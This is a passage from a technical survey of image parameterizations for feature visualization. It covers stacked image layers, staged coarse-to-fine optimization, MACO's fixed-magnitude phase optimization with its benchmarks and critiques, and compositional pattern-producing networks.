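It is harder to tell how much of the picture's quality comes from the network, because other parts of the method also shape the picture. The image layers supply the balance of coarse and fine structure, the shifts favour patterns that work in many positions, and the noise makes faint patterns less useful. Requiring three models to agree discourages patterns that exploit the weaknesses of only one. A run of 100 steps also leaves little time for fine detail to build up.

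The text prompts also affect the result, and several of the published images combine more than one weighted prompt. A term that rewards or penalizes a certain look changes the objective, so images made with such terms do not show what the layers or the main prompt would achieve alone.

Fort and Whitaker acknowledge that the method fails with some CLIP models and that they have no complete theory of why it works. The failures suggest that success depends partly on the network, since every model had the same parameterization, and are evidence against extending the claim to discriminative models in general.

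*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) provides better evidence. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 3 4B, a language model that also accepts images. For a word such as "Jupiter", they took the model's activations at a chosen layer, subtracted the average over 100 other words, and optimized an image to produce activations pointing in the same direction. They then asked GPT-5, which had played no part in the optimization, to name what the image showed.

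The experiment covered over 100 concepts at seven of the model's 34 layers. When GPT-5 was told the category, it recognized more than half of the animal images made from layer 1. Without that hint, it recognized about 45% of them, but few images from most other categories.

With the category hint, GPT-5 recognized about 40% of the animals made from layer 10 but almost none from layers 15 and 20. All three sets of images used the same parameterization, augmentations, learning rate and number of steps, so the parameterization cannot produce recognizable animals by itself. The researchers do not conclude that the middle layers lack the relevant information, because a failed optimization could give the same result. InternVL 3 8B, another model that accepts images, showed no such drop.

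Recognition by GPT-5 is a limited test of whether an image shows the intended object. Wybitul and colleagues report that people would not easily recognize many of the images that GPT-5 identified. Patterns that fool one network sometimes fool another, so agreement between two models does not guarantee that a picture shows the object. Many of the images also contained written words describing the concept instead of a picture of it, so GPT-5 may have identified them only by reading the words.

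The researchers also warn that the regularization may be too strict and hide real matches between text and images. They used 23 layer sizes, from 8×8 to 448×448 in steps of 20 pixels. Under ideal interpolation, waves of up to three cycles all get the same gain, while waves of 4 to 13 cycles get about a seventh as much. The 8×8 layer alone supplies 86% of the gain for the coarsest waves. A run of 600 steps could therefore miss a concept that depends mostly on fine texture, even if the network represents it well.

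### Enlarging the image in stages

Coarse-to-fine optimization also uses several resolutions, but one after another. The program optimizes a small image, enlarges the result and continues at the new size. The pystiche style-transfer tutorial *Image optimization with pyramid* explains that the low resolutions form the coarse structures and the higher ones add detail, and that this may shorten the run and improve the result. Bladon and Bent applied the same principle in their three-stage runs on the TRIBE v2 brain model.

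A small canvas cannot hold fine waves, and each enlargement makes room for finer ones. If the program optimizes pixels at every stage, plain gradient ascent uses the same step size for every wave on the current canvas. The early stages therefore affect the result only through the starting image they pass on, which may lie in the basin of attraction of a smoother solution. They do nothing to stop speckle from forming in the last stage.

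A recipe by Rodríguez-Betancourt and Casasola-Murillo (2026), in *Hypersolid*, adds separate measures against speckle. Hypersolid is a method for training vision networks without labels. To see what a trained network retains of a photograph, the researchers optimized a new image until the network gave it nearly the same output vector, a technique called feature inversion. The procedure is as follows:

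1. Start with a canvas of 28×28 pixels.
2. Optimize its pixels for 4,000 steps with Adam at a learning rate of 0.05, shifting the image randomly by up to 32 pixels.
3. Every 50 steps, blur the image slightly, with a Gaussian of width 0.5 pixels.
4. Enlarge the canvas by bicubic interpolation and repeat at 56, 112, 168 and 224 pixels.

The objective combines the cosine distance between the two output vectors with a total variation penalty of weight 2. A full run takes 20,000 steps, with about 400 blurs. One blur reduces the finest horizontal wave to about 57% of its strength and a checkerboard to about a third, but barely affects a wave of ten cycles on the final canvas.

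The penalty's scale is worth checking when reproducing the recipe, because the published formula sums the differences over all pixels, whereas the researchers' code probably averages them. On a 224-pixel image, an average difference of 0.05 between neighbours would give a summed penalty of about 10,000 per colour channel. The cosine distance can never exceed 2, so the best image would be almost flat.

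The inversions of the Hypersolid network kept the overall composition of the photographs, with one boat on the sea where the original had one, but lost much of the fine detail. The same recipe applied to a network trained with DINO, another label-free method, gave more realistic pictures but repeated objects, and one picture had a boat in the sky. Because the recipe was the same, this difference is evidence about the networks, although Rodríguez-Betancourt and Casasola-Murillo caution that they looked at only a few images. The loss of fine detail is weaker evidence, since the penalty and the blur remove it whether or not the network retained it.

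### Choosing between layers and stages

Optimizing all the layers together works better when the overall arrangement may need to change late in the run, because the program can still use the small layers to move a large shape quickly after details have formed. In a staged run, the program can by then adjust only full-size pixels, so a misplaced shape changes no faster than the speckle around it. Layers also suit short runs, as in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*. They suit small edits to an existing photograph too, since the program can add their sum to any starting image.

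Stages are more useful when the main difficulty is finding a single coherent arrangement, or when adding fine texture improves the objective from the first step. They can also save computation, but only if the network accepts small inputs. If the program must enlarge a 28-pixel canvas to 224 pixels before every evaluation, each step takes almost as much computation as one at full size.

The two methods can also be combined. ImStack can build an image from only its first few layers, so a program can optimize the broad shapes before it optimizes the whole stack. The coarse layers stay adjustable after the fine ones are added.

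## Fixing the magnitude spectrum and optimizing only the phase

Magnitude constrained optimization (MACO) sets an upper limit on fine detail, whereas scaled Fourier coefficients and stacked image layers only slow its growth. MACO fixes the magnitude of each wave at its average over natural photographs and optimizes only the phases, which determine where the crests fall. Fel, Boissin and colleagues introduced the method in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023).

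### Too much fine detail on a vision transformer

Fel and colleagues developed MACO because scaled Fourier coefficients had failed on recent networks. They tested the scaled coefficients of Olah and colleagues on one such network, a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into square patches and passes information between them. They made ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, maximizing the class logit each time, and compared the average spectrum of these images with that of ImageNet's training photographs. The optimized images had far more energy at high frequencies. Images optimized for older networks such as LeNet and VGG did not have this excess, and adding more random transformations did not solve the problem on modern networks.

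The researchers suggest that the frequency scale stops working when a network is too deep. They did not test this, and a ViT differs from VGG in much more than depth. Max pooling added much of the fine detail to ResNet50's gradient, but the ViT has no max pooling, so its excess fine detail must have another source. The frequency scale can only delay fine detail, whatever the source.

### The algorithm

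Let $r_k$ be the average magnitude of wave $k$ over a large set of photographs, and let $\varphi_k$ be its phase. The image is

$$x=F^{-1}\left(r\,e^{i\varphi}\right)$$

and the procedure has seven steps:

1. Take the Fourier transform of many photographs and average the magnitudes at each frequency to obtain $r$. Store the result, which works for any network.
2. Draw a random starting phase for every wave.
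3. Build the image from $r$ and the current phases.
4. Add uniform random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to each pixel.
5. Crop a random part of the image and resize it to the network's input size. The crop size comes from a normal distribution with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.1.
6. Compute the objective and its gradient with respect to the phases, then update the phases with NAdam, a variant of Adam with a modified momentum term, at a learning rate of 1.0.
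7. Return to step 3 until the run reaches 256 steps.

Each coefficient now has one variable where it had two, and the program needs neither a penalty nor a frequency scale.

The starting image already has the spectrum of an average photograph, but its random phases make it look like clouds. The constraint therefore guarantees only a natural spectrum, and Fel and colleagues overstate its effect when they write that it keeps the results within the space of natural images.

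The paper gives the average crop size as 25% of the image, which could mean a quarter of the width or a quarter of the area. On the benchmark's 512-pixel canvas, a quarter of the width is 128 pixels. A network with a 224-pixel input would receive that crop enlarged 1.75 times, so the finest wave on the canvas would have a period of 3.5 pixels at the input, and the crops alone would keep the finest detail from the network. A quarter of the area would be a crop 256 pixels wide, which the program would shrink slightly. The code also needs a minimum crop size, because the normal distribution gives a negative size about once in 160 draws.

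### The transparency map

MACO also produces a map of which parts of the image matter. Backpropagation computes the gradient for every pixel before it computes the gradients for the phases, so the program only has to store the pixel gradients and average them over the run. Fel and colleagues compare this to SmoothGrad, a saliency method that averages gradients over noisy copies of a photograph. They use the map to make the less important parts of the finished image transparent.

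The map shows where the objective was sensitive during the run, including the early steps when the image still looked mostly like clouds. It can also favour the centre. If the program places quarter-width crops uniformly within the canvas, a pixel within the central half of both the width and the height lies in about one crop in nine, while a pixel at the border lies in almost none. Border pixels therefore gather little gradient even if the network would respond strongly to a pattern there.

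### The gradient for a phase

The effect of a phase on the image follows from the formula for a single wave. With a length-preserving Fourier transform and $N$ pixels, wave $k$ and its mirrored partner together add

$$\frac{2r_k}{\sqrt N}\cos(\omega_k\cdot p+\varphi_k)$$

to the pixel at position $p$, where $\omega_k$ is the wave's frequency. Let $g$ be the pixel gradient, and write its Fourier coefficient for this wave as $\hat g_k=|\hat g_k|e^{i\gamma_k}$. Differentiating the cosine and summing over all pixels gives

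$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial\varphi_k}=-\frac{2r_k}{\sqrt N}\sum_p g(p)\sin(\omega_k\cdot p+\varphi_k)=2r_k\,|\hat g_k|\sin(\gamma_k-\varphi_k)$$

A small change $\Delta\varphi_k$ in a phase moves its coefficient by $r_k\,\Delta\varphi_k$, so the gradient for the phase is proportional to the fixed magnitude $r_k$. Under plain gradient ascent, the phase step is proportional to this gradient, and the resulting change in the image is proportional to $r_k^2$, just as it is proportional to $s(f)^2$ with scaled coefficients. Average magnitudes in photographs fall roughly as $1/f$, so MACO keeps about the same frequency weighting as Lucid's default scale. Under Adam or NAdam, one factor of $r_k$ cancels, so the change is proportional to $r_k$.

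MACO's constraint is hard because each coefficient can only move around a circle of radius $r_k$, whereas a scaled coefficient can move anywhere in the complex plane. Once a wave has the phase $\gamma_k$, the sine is zero and the wave stops changing. With scaled coefficients, the same gradient would keep increasing the wave's amplitude.

At a learning rate of 1.0, a phase with a steady gradient turns by about one radian, or 57 degrees, per step. No phase needs to turn by more than 180 degrees, so three or four steps are enough for coarse and fine waves alike. A scaled Fourier run, by contrast, builds coarse structure first, and its length controls how much fine detail appears. In a MACO run with NAdam, fine waves can settle as early as coarse ones, and a longer run cannot make them stronger. Further steps still help because each random crop gives a different gradient and because $\gamma_k$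 changes as the image changes.

### A unit with a linear response

For a unit that responds linearly, $f(x)=\sum_p g(p)x(p)$ with a constant $g$, and the problem has an exact solution. In terms of waves, the activation is

$$f=\sum_k r_k\,|\hat g_k|\cos(\varphi_k-\gamma_k)$$

Each term is largest when its phase $\varphi_k$ equals the gradient's phase $\gamma_k$. There are no other maxima where the optimizer could get stuck.

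Plain gradient ascent on scaled Fourier coefficients, starting from grey, gives the image the same phases. Its magnitudes are proportional to $s(f)^2|\hat g_k|$, so waves that affect the unit more appear more strongly. MACO instead fixes the magnitudes to those of an average photograph, so the finished image does not directly show which frequencies the unit responds to most.

On a row of four pixels, a unit with weights 1, 0, −1, 0 responds only to the one-cycle wave. If the fixed magnitudes are 2 for that wave and 1 for the two-cycle wave, MACO ends with either 2.5, −0.5, −1.5, −0.5 or 1.5, 0.5, −2.5, 0.5, depending on the starting phase of the two-cycle wave. The activation is 4 in both cases. The two-cycle wave, which alternates between neighbouring pixels, doesn't affect the activation, but MACO has to include it at its full fixed magnitude, whereas scaled ascent from grey would leave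 it out.

The same effect is less clear-cut in a deep network, where few waves have exactly zero gradient. Under NAdam, even a very weak gradient can determine a wave's phase if its sign stays constant, because the optimizer divides by the gradient's typical size. Waves that hardly affect the unit can therefore look as important to it as those that strongly activate it.

### What a fixed spectrum rules out

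The power spectrum determines an image's autocorrelation, which measures how similar the image is to a shifted copy of itself. For a shift $d$ that wraps around at the edges,

$$C(d)=\frac1N\sum_p x(p)\,x(p+d)=\frac1N\sum_k r_k^2\cos(\omega_k\cdot d)$$

The phases do not appear on the right-hand side, so every MACO image made with the same $r$ has the same autocorrelation, whatever the network or objective. It also has the same total contrast and average similarity between neighbouring pixels. If $r$ falls as $1/f$ on a 224-pixel canvas, waves with periods under four pixels always hold about 15% of the contrast energy, so the image cannot be uniformly blurred or full of speckle.

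MACO also cannot fill the canvas with regular stripes or honeycomb. Such a pattern matches itself when shifted by one period, so its autocorrelation has a peak at that distance. A photograph of a brick wall has such peaks, but averaging over a large collection to get $r$ removes them. This matters for channels that detect textures, since a channel objective normally fills the canvas with copies of one pattern. MACO can still place the copies irregularly or confine the texture to part of the image.

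The constraint also excludes a small object on a perfectly plain background. Such an image's autocorrelation would be constant for shifts larger than the object, whereas an average photograph's keeps falling. MACO therefore has to put something around the object, which is one reason for the transparency map.

These limits hold exactly only for the full image that the inverse transform produces. Applying a sigmoid afterwards changes the spectrum, and each crop has its own spectrum. The network can therefore receive a crop with much more fine detail than a photograph, as long as other parts of the canvas have less.

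### Colour

*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks* gives its formulas for a single-channel image and does not explain how MACO handles colour. The choice of colour variables matters more in MACO than when the Fourier coefficients are only scaled, because MACO fixes a magnitude for each variable.

Suppose the program stores a separate magnitude spectrum for each of red, green and blue, and optimizes their phases independently. A wave with the same magnitude in all three channels is pure grey if its phases match, but pure colour if they are 120 degrees apart, because the channels then cancel in brightness. Random phases put two thirds of the energy into colour on average, so natural magnitudes in each channel do not prevent colour noise.

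With decorrelated colours, the fixed magnitudes determine the balance between brightness and colour. Using Lucid's matrix, brightness has about 91% of the energy before the sigmoid and colour about 9%, whatever the phases. The program must measure $r$ on photographs converted to the same decorrelated variables, because a spectrum measured in red, green and blue would give the colour axes far too much energy.

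Fixing the magnitudes also forces colour into the image when the unit is insensitive to hue. The phases of the colour variables are then nearly arbitrary, but their fixed magnitudes still produce visible colour. This could contribute to the phantom objects that Fel and colleagues report in their ViT images. They interpret these objects as a sign that the network is insensitive to hue, perhaps because training augmented the photographs with colour changes, and they may be right. Repeating the run with the colour magnitudes set to zero would show which of the phantom shapes depend on colour.

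### Benchmark scores

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with scaled Fourier coefficients and with pixel variables on a ViT, FlexiViT (a vision transformer that accepts several patch sizes) and ResNetV2 (a revised ResNet). For each network and method, they made 500 images, each for a different ImageNet class, and computed three scores.

The plausibility score is the distance from an optimized image to the nearest photograph of its class, measured in a network's intermediate activations. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the mean and covariance of Inception v3's activations on the optimized images with those on the photographs. Lower is better for both. The transfer score is the share of images that another classifier assigns to the intended class, and the last rows of the table show its average over six classifiers.

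| Score | Network | MACO | Scaled Fourier | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | FlexiViT | 1,473 | 1,815 | 1,866 |
| Plausibility | ViT | 1,097 | 1,817 | 1,920 |
| Plausibility | ResNetV2 | 1,248 | 1,837 | 1,933 |
| FID | FlexiViT | 231 | 250 | 247 |
| FID | ViT | 242 | 258 | 269 |
| FID | ResNetV2 | 313 | 318 | 346 |
| Transfer, average | FlexiViT | 81% | 40% | not given |
| Transfer, average | ViT | 64% | 40% | not given |
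| Transfer, average | ResNetV2 | 91% | 38% | not given |

MACO did best on every score. Its advantage over scaled Fourier coefficients was 19% to 40% in plausibility but only 2% to 8% in FID. It also led in all 18 transfer comparisons, by 11 to 70 percentage points. Scaled coefficients usually ranked above pixel variables, but pixel variables had a slightly better FID on FlexiViT.

The transfer result is the most informative of the three, because a pattern specific to one network should not fool six others. Agreement between networks is still weaker evidence than recognition by people. FID is harder to interpret. Estimates from 500 images are biased upwards, and the researchers computed it on the central 299×299 pixels of each 512×512 image, about a third of the area. The constraint could also improve FID and plausibility just by giving the images a natural spectrum, without adding meaningful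 content. The benchmark has no random-phase images with natural magnitudes, which would have shown how large that effect is.

The main difficulty in comparing the methods is that they used different augmentations. The Fourier and pixel runs used ten transformations from Lucid, whereas MACO used large random crops and noise. The scores therefore compare each method together with its augmentations, and cannot isolate the effect of fixing the magnitudes.

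### How much does the constraint contribute?

An ablation on FlexiViT comes closer to answering this. The researchers removed parts of MACO cumulatively across the first four rows below. They also tested scaled Fourier coefficients with and without augmentations.

| Version | Plausibility | FID | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MACO | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| Without the transparency map | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
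| Also without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Also without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Scaled Fourier | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Scaled Fourier without augmentations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

The fairest test of fixing the magnitudes is to compare MACO with scaled Fourier coefficients, both without augmentations. MACO's plausibility is then 4% better, but its FID is 4% worse (324.5 against 312.5), so fixing the magnitudes does not explain the full method's better FID. Crops had the largest effect, reducing MACO's FID from 299.2 to 208.1.

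Fel and colleagues conclude that Fourier optimization benefits less from augmentations than MACO does, but they used different augmentations for the two methods. They did not test scaled Fourier coefficients with MACO's crops and noise, a comparison needed to tell whether the crops suit a fixed spectrum particularly well or help any parameterization just as much.

The transparency map accounts for 46 of the 102 points by which full MACO beats augmented Fourier in plausibility, although the researchers write that it has no significant effect on the scores.

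Judging by the logits, the constraint limits the optimizer very little. Without augmentations, MACO reached a logit of 11.7 and scaled Fourier 12.4, even though MACO had half as many variables and a fixed amount of energy at every frequency. Its FID was also the worst in the table. Patterns that activate the class strongly without looking like photographs can evidently have a natural spectrum, and suppressing them requires the crops and noise.

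The values in the ablation do not match those in the benchmark. For FlexiViT, MACO's plausibility was 1,473 in one and 571.7 in the other, and its FID was 231 and 211. The FID gap between MACO and scaled Fourier was 20 points in one and 48 in the other. The paper does not explain these differences, so comparisons are safer within each table than between them.

### A test with human participants

The researchers also tested whether the images help people predict a network's behaviour. In each trial, participants saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a grey square hiding a different part, and chose the copy they thought would activate a given class logit more strongly. Depending on their group, they also saw four scaled Fourier images for that class, four MACO images with the transparency map, four MACO images without it, or no visualizations.

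The researchers recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174. Each participant completed 57 trials, covering 19 classes on each of VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT. In an earlier pilot with 42 people, participants who saw no visualizations were right 83% of the time, because one of the squares often covered only background. For the main study, the researchers moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object.

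Both MACO groups did significantly better than the group without visualizations, and better than the Fourier group. Compared with no visualizations, MACO roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer with the transparency map and multiplied them by 2.5 without it. Someone who would be right 60% of the time without any images would therefore be right about 75% of the time using MACO with the map and 79% using MACO without it. The difference between the two versions was not significant, so the study provides no evidence that the map helps people.

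The Fourier group did not differ significantly from the group without visualizations. Fel and colleagues conclude that the older method does not help, but the data don't support so strong a conclusion. The published differences imply that the method multiplied the odds by about 1.3, which would raise 60% to 66% in the same example. If this estimate is about as uncertain as the other comparisons, the true effect could range from almost nothing to a factor of about 1.7.

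The study is better evidence for MACO than the automatic scores, because it measures a skill that visualizations are supposed to support. However, every target was a whole class, such as broccoli or a Nile crocodile, so recognizing the class and choosing the copy in which it was less hidden would often be enough. The results may not extend to hidden channels, whose meanings have no ready names. The evidence is also limited for deeper networks, which MACO was designed for. Participants found the ViT harder to predict than the other two networks, but the chosen statistical model treated the benefit of each kind of visualization as equal across all three. A version that allowed the benefit to differ fitted almost equally well. The analysis therefore supports an average advantage across the networks but does not establish a larger advantage on the ViT.

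### Does phase carry recognition?

MACO rests on the claim that people recognize objects by phase and not by magnitude. The classic evidence is an experiment in which Oppenheim and Lim (1981) combined the magnitudes of one image with the phases of another. The result was recognizable as the image that had supplied the phases. *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (Yıldırım, 2026) describes this experiment and extends it to networks.

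This shows that natural images can exchange magnitudes and remain recognizable, but not that magnitudes never matter. Most photographs have similar spectra, so an exchange often changes little. It can do more damage to textures with unusual spectra, such as the field of grass that Field named as an exception. The human evidence is also mixed. One of the five works that Fel and colleagues cite for the claim is a 2004 paper by Guyader and colleagues whose title calls rapid scene categorization "an amplitude-based process". The role of magnitudes may well differ between recognizing scenes and recognizing objects.

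For feature visualization, it matters more whether networks rely on phase. Yıldırım repeated the exchange with 2,488 pairs of ImageNet photographs from different classes. Given the recombined images, two networks built around Fourier transforms, PRISM2D and GFNet, predicted the class of the photograph that supplied the phase only about 14% of the time. Chance was 1%, so phase had some influence, but much less than it has on people. The other 86% of predictions did not necessarily match the class of the photograph that supplied the magnitudes, because a network can also assign a recombined image to a third class.

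The same study found a much stronger effect inside the networks. Yıldırım took one photograph's activations at a chosen layer, kept their magnitudes, and gave them the phases or signs of another photograph's activations. In the last block, the prediction matched the photograph that supplied the phases or signs in 91% of cases for a ViT, 88% for ResNet-50, 76% for PRISM2D and 75% for GFNet. Another test replaced the magnitude of each activation with its average over a batch of images. Accuracy stayed close to normal in the ViT, PRISM2D and GFNet, but fell almost to chance in ResNet-50, which sets negative activations to zero and so has to carry the information in the magnitudes.

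These results provide little direct evidence about MACO. The figures quoted for the ViT and ResNet-50 are for the sign of each activation, not the phase of a wave in the input image. Yıldırım concludes that the networks build their phase code internally rather than inheriting it from the pixels. MACO constrains the pixels, where the measured effect was weak. Yıldırım also cites Chen and colleagues (2021), who found that convolutional networks rely on magnitude more than people do. If so, MACO fixes something that matters more to the network than to the person looking at the image.

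A simple way to test the premise for a particular network is to replace the magnitudes of ordinary validation photographs with MACO's fixed spectrum, keep their phases, and measure the network's accuracy. If accuracy barely falls, the constraint removes little that the network needs for those classes. If accuracy falls sharply for some classes, MACO images for those classes are likely to mislead. Neither the MACO paper nor Yıldırım's study includes this test.

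### When a natural spectrum hides what the network uses

Fel and colleagues warn that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation. They add that revealing some of a network's features, including spurious ones, may require images that depart from the natural spectrum. Such images would score worse on the metrics Fel and colleagues use, so choosing a method by those scores could favour one that hides spurious features.

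The excess fine detail in the ViT images makes them hard to read, but it also shows that the network's logits respond to detail that photographs rarely contain. MACO images alone don't show this. To test how much the excess matters, one can replace the magnitudes of a finished scaled Fourier image with the natural average, keep its phases, and measure the activation again. A sharp fall means that the extra energy was driving the unit. If the activation hardly changes, the natural-looking version is a fair substitute.

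### Later uses

Besides class logits, the original MACO paper visualized channels in four blocks of FlexiViT and made images that reproduce a photograph's activations in a ViT. It also visualized concept vectors from a ResNet50 for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The researchers published these visualizations on a website called Lens, next to the photograph crops that best match each concept.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, used the method to make images with as little meaning as possible for use in the deletion metric. This metric tests a saliency map by replacing the pixels it ranks as most important in a photograph and measuring how quickly the classifier's output falls. The replacement, or baseline, is usually black, grey, blurred or noisy, and the choice strongly affects which saliency method scores best. Black or grey areas can also carry information for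 a network, which may confidently assign a class to a blank image.

Picard and colleagues therefore optimized the phases to bring the activations of the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible:

$$\varphi^{*}=\arg\min_{\varphi}\left\lVert f_{\ell}\left(F^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\right)\right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the network up to that layer. The fixed magnitudes suit this task because they prevent the optimizer from returning a flat image. The resulting images looked very different from one network to another. In tests on a ResNet50 and a ViT, these images removed class information more effectively than the usual baselines, and their activations stayed closer to those of the training photographs. However, the fixed spectrum describes only the complete image, and the metric uses pieces of that image pasted into a photograph.

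*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) uses MACO as one stage of a system that explains a classifier's decisions in words. For each photograph, the system finds the six neurons that contributed most to the prediction, optimizes an image to activate them, and looks for short descriptions that match the image's features. To check the optimized images, the researchers fed them back into the classifier and counted how often it gave the same prediction as for the photograph, across 1,000 photographs from 200 classes.

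The classifier repeated its prediction for 92% of the images with ResNet-50, but for only 11% with a ViT. When Yamauchi and colleagues used neurons from a sparse autoencoder trained on the ViT's features, the rate rose to 99%. Among networks trained with DINO, it rose from 8% to 89% for a smaller ViT but fell from 79% to 48% for a ResNet-50. The parameterization was the same throughout, so these differences come from the objective and the network. MACO's success with the ViT's class logits does not extend to every set of neurons. The check also relies on the classifier's output, so it would not detect images that activate the right class for reasons no person could see.

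Horama provides MACO for PyTorch, and Xplique's *Modern Feature Visualization (MaCo)* describes a TensorFlow version. Both implementations return the image with its transparency map. Horama also offers a Fourier method, but its documentation lists only MACO as an official reproduction, so comparing Horama's two functions does not compare MACO with the 2017 recipe.

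## Coordinate networks, linked images, transparency and 3D textures

MACO lets the optimizer choose a phase for every wave. A coordinate network gives the optimizer far less freedom, because a few thousand weights produce every pixel. Other parameterizations replace the single flat picture with a series of related images, an image with transparent parts or the surface of a 3D model.

### Compositional pattern-producing networks

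A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) is a small network that takes a position and returns a colour:

$$(x,y)\;\xrightarrow{\text{CPPN}}\;(r,g,b)$$

The program draws an image by running the same network on each pixel's coordinates. It optimizes the network's weights and biases.

CPPNs come from research on artificial evolution. In *Exploiting Regularity Without Development* (2006), Stanley started from the chemical gradients that mark each cell's position in an embryo. An embryo needs time to build such a gradient, but a formula can describe it directly. A Gaussian function of the horizontal coordinate, peaking in the middle, gives left–right symmetry. A sine of the vertical coordinate gives repeating segments, and feeding one function into another combines their regularities. The longer article *Compositional pattern producing networks* (2007) supports the idea with images that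 people bred interactively.

The best-known collection of such images comes from Picbreeder, a website that Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) describe in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. A visitor saw 15 images and picked the parents of the next generation. An algorithm called NEAT then mutated the networks, adding neurons and connections over time. This process suits open-ended exploration better than a fixed target. *CPPN2GAN* (2020) notes that training a CPPN to recreate a particular image is difficult.

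Gradient training can also find the weights. In 2014 Andrej Karpathy published a browser demonstration that fitted a coordinate network to a given photograph. *the frog of cifar 10* (2016) trained a coordinate network against a second network, which was trained to distinguish the coordinate network's images from real photographs. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* later trained the weights on a feature visualization objective.

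The notebook published with that article builds the CPPN in three steps:

1. Give every pixel an $x$ and a $y$ between $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$, so that each coordinate has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Pass the coordinates through eight layers of 24 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum $a$ of its inputs, adds a bias, and outputs two numbers, $\arctan(a)/0.67$ and $\arctan^2(a)/0.6$.
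3. Combine the outputs of the last layer into three colour values, with a sigmoid on each.

The divisors keep the outputs at a typical size of about 1, so the signal neither fades nor explodes across layers. In the first layer, the arctangent separates the two sides of a straight line. Its square is zero on the line and rises equally on both sides, much like Stanley's Gaussian inverted. This network therefore produces mirrored shapes easily, so a symmetrical result is weak evidence that the visualized unit responds more strongly to symmetry.

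The CPPN has 8,451 weights and biases, while a 224×224 image has 150,528 colour values. Lucent keeps the same defaults of eight layers and 24 channels. In the notebook, the final layer's weights start at zero, so the first image is uniformly grey. The optimizer is Adam, run for 512 steps at a learning rate of 0.004 or 0.005. There are no random transformations, so the CPPN has to limit fine detail without them.

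### Why one weight changes the whole image

The network uses the same weights to compute every pixel. Changing one weight therefore changes the colour of nearly every pixel, and the gradient for that weight is a sum over the whole image.

A simple example of the effect is a grey row whose brightness at coordinate $x$ is $z=wx+b$. The gradient for $w$ is the sum of each pixel's gradient times its coordinate. On a row of 224 pixels, a gradient of −1 on the left half and +1 on the right half adds up to about 195. A gradient that alternates between −1 and +1 from one pixel to the next adds up to a magnitude of only 1.7, because neighbouring terms nearly cancel. Even that remainder produces a gentle ramp, because this network cannot represent an alternating pattern.

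For a full CPPN, the preconditioner is $JJ^{\top}$, where $J$ contains the derivative of every colour value with respect to every weight. $J$ has 8,451 columns, so each step is confined to a subspace of at most 8,451 of the image's 150,528 dimensions. $J$ depends on the current weights, so the preconditioner changes as the image develops, whereas a Fourier scale stays fixed during the run.

This sharing also makes CPPNs awkward to correct. A CPPN has no variable for a single corner of the picture, and weights that would sharpen an eye also affect the background. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* compares the results to light paintings, with broad sweeps of colour that gradually acquire detail. Much of this attractive look comes from the CPPN rather than the network under study.

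### Which frequencies a coordinate network reaches first

Networks trained by gradient descent usually fit smooth functions before rapidly varying ones, a tendency known as spectral bias. Rahaman and colleagues demonstrated it in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2019) by training networks on sums of sine waves. The networks fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the high-frequency ones had larger amplitudes.

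This happens because of the preconditioner $JJ^{\top}$. If $J$ changes little during training, $JJ^{\top}$ can be split into patterns that each grow at their own rate. For ordinary coordinate networks, the fastest-growing patterns are smooth. A squared-error fit then behaves like the quadratic example with one coarse and one fine component, with each pattern's rate replacing the squared scale.

The notebook's starting weights also favour broad shapes. A typical first-layer weight is about 0.71, and the coordinates span about 3.5 units, so a neuron's input changes by about 2.4 across the picture. The arctangent rises just once over that distance, so finer structure has to come from later layers or from larger weights.

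One way to reach fine detail sooner is to turn the coordinates into waves before the first layer. In *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains* (2020), Tancik and colleagues used the mapping

$$\gamma(p)=\big(\cos 2\pi Bp,\ \sin 2\pi Bp\big)$$

where $p$ is the position, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $B$ is a fixed matrix of random numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each row of $B$ gives the frequencies of one wave.

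In a simplified case with very many waves, a single linear layer on top of them, and plain gradient ascent, the step for a wave of $k$ cycles is exactly proportional to $e^{-k^2/2\sigma^2}$. The table gives each step relative to that of a one-cycle wave, assuming equally strong gradients.

| Cycles across the image | Fourier features, $\sigma=10$ | Fourier features, $\sigma=30$ | Scaled Fourier coefficients, $1/f$ |
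|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 1/100 |
| 30 | 1/90 | 0.61 | 1/900 |
| 50 | 1/267,000 | 1/4 | 1/2,500 |

Fourier features treat all waves up to about $\sigma$ cycles almost equally and then cut off sharply, whereas a $1/f$ scale falls steadily. Further hidden layers blur this cut-off because they can combine waves into finer ones. With a large $\sigma$, speckle can grow almost as fast as the outline of an object, which removes much of the reason for using a coordinate network in feature visualization.

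Sinusoidal networks use a sine as the activation function throughout. In *Implicit Neural Representations with Periodic Activation Functions* (2020), Sitzmann and colleagues multiplied the first layer's input by a factor of about 30, so that the sine completes several cycles across the image. This factor has much the same role as $\sigma$. They also chose the starting weights to keep the signal stable in deep networks.

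All three works mostly fitted known signals, where reproducing fine detail counts as success. Feature visualization has no correct image to match, and part of an ordinary CPPN's appeal is that it is slow to learn fine detail.

### Depth and resolution

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* reports that deeper CPPNs produce finer detail than shallow ones. Repeated folding shows how this can happen. The function $t(x)=1-|2x-1|$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Applying it twice gives two peaks, and applying it eight times gives 128. A layer that computes absolute values, which the notebook offers as an alternative to arctangents, can make such folds. Eight of these layers could therefore produce more than the 112 cycles that fit on a 224-pixel row, though gradient training may never find the precise weights needed.

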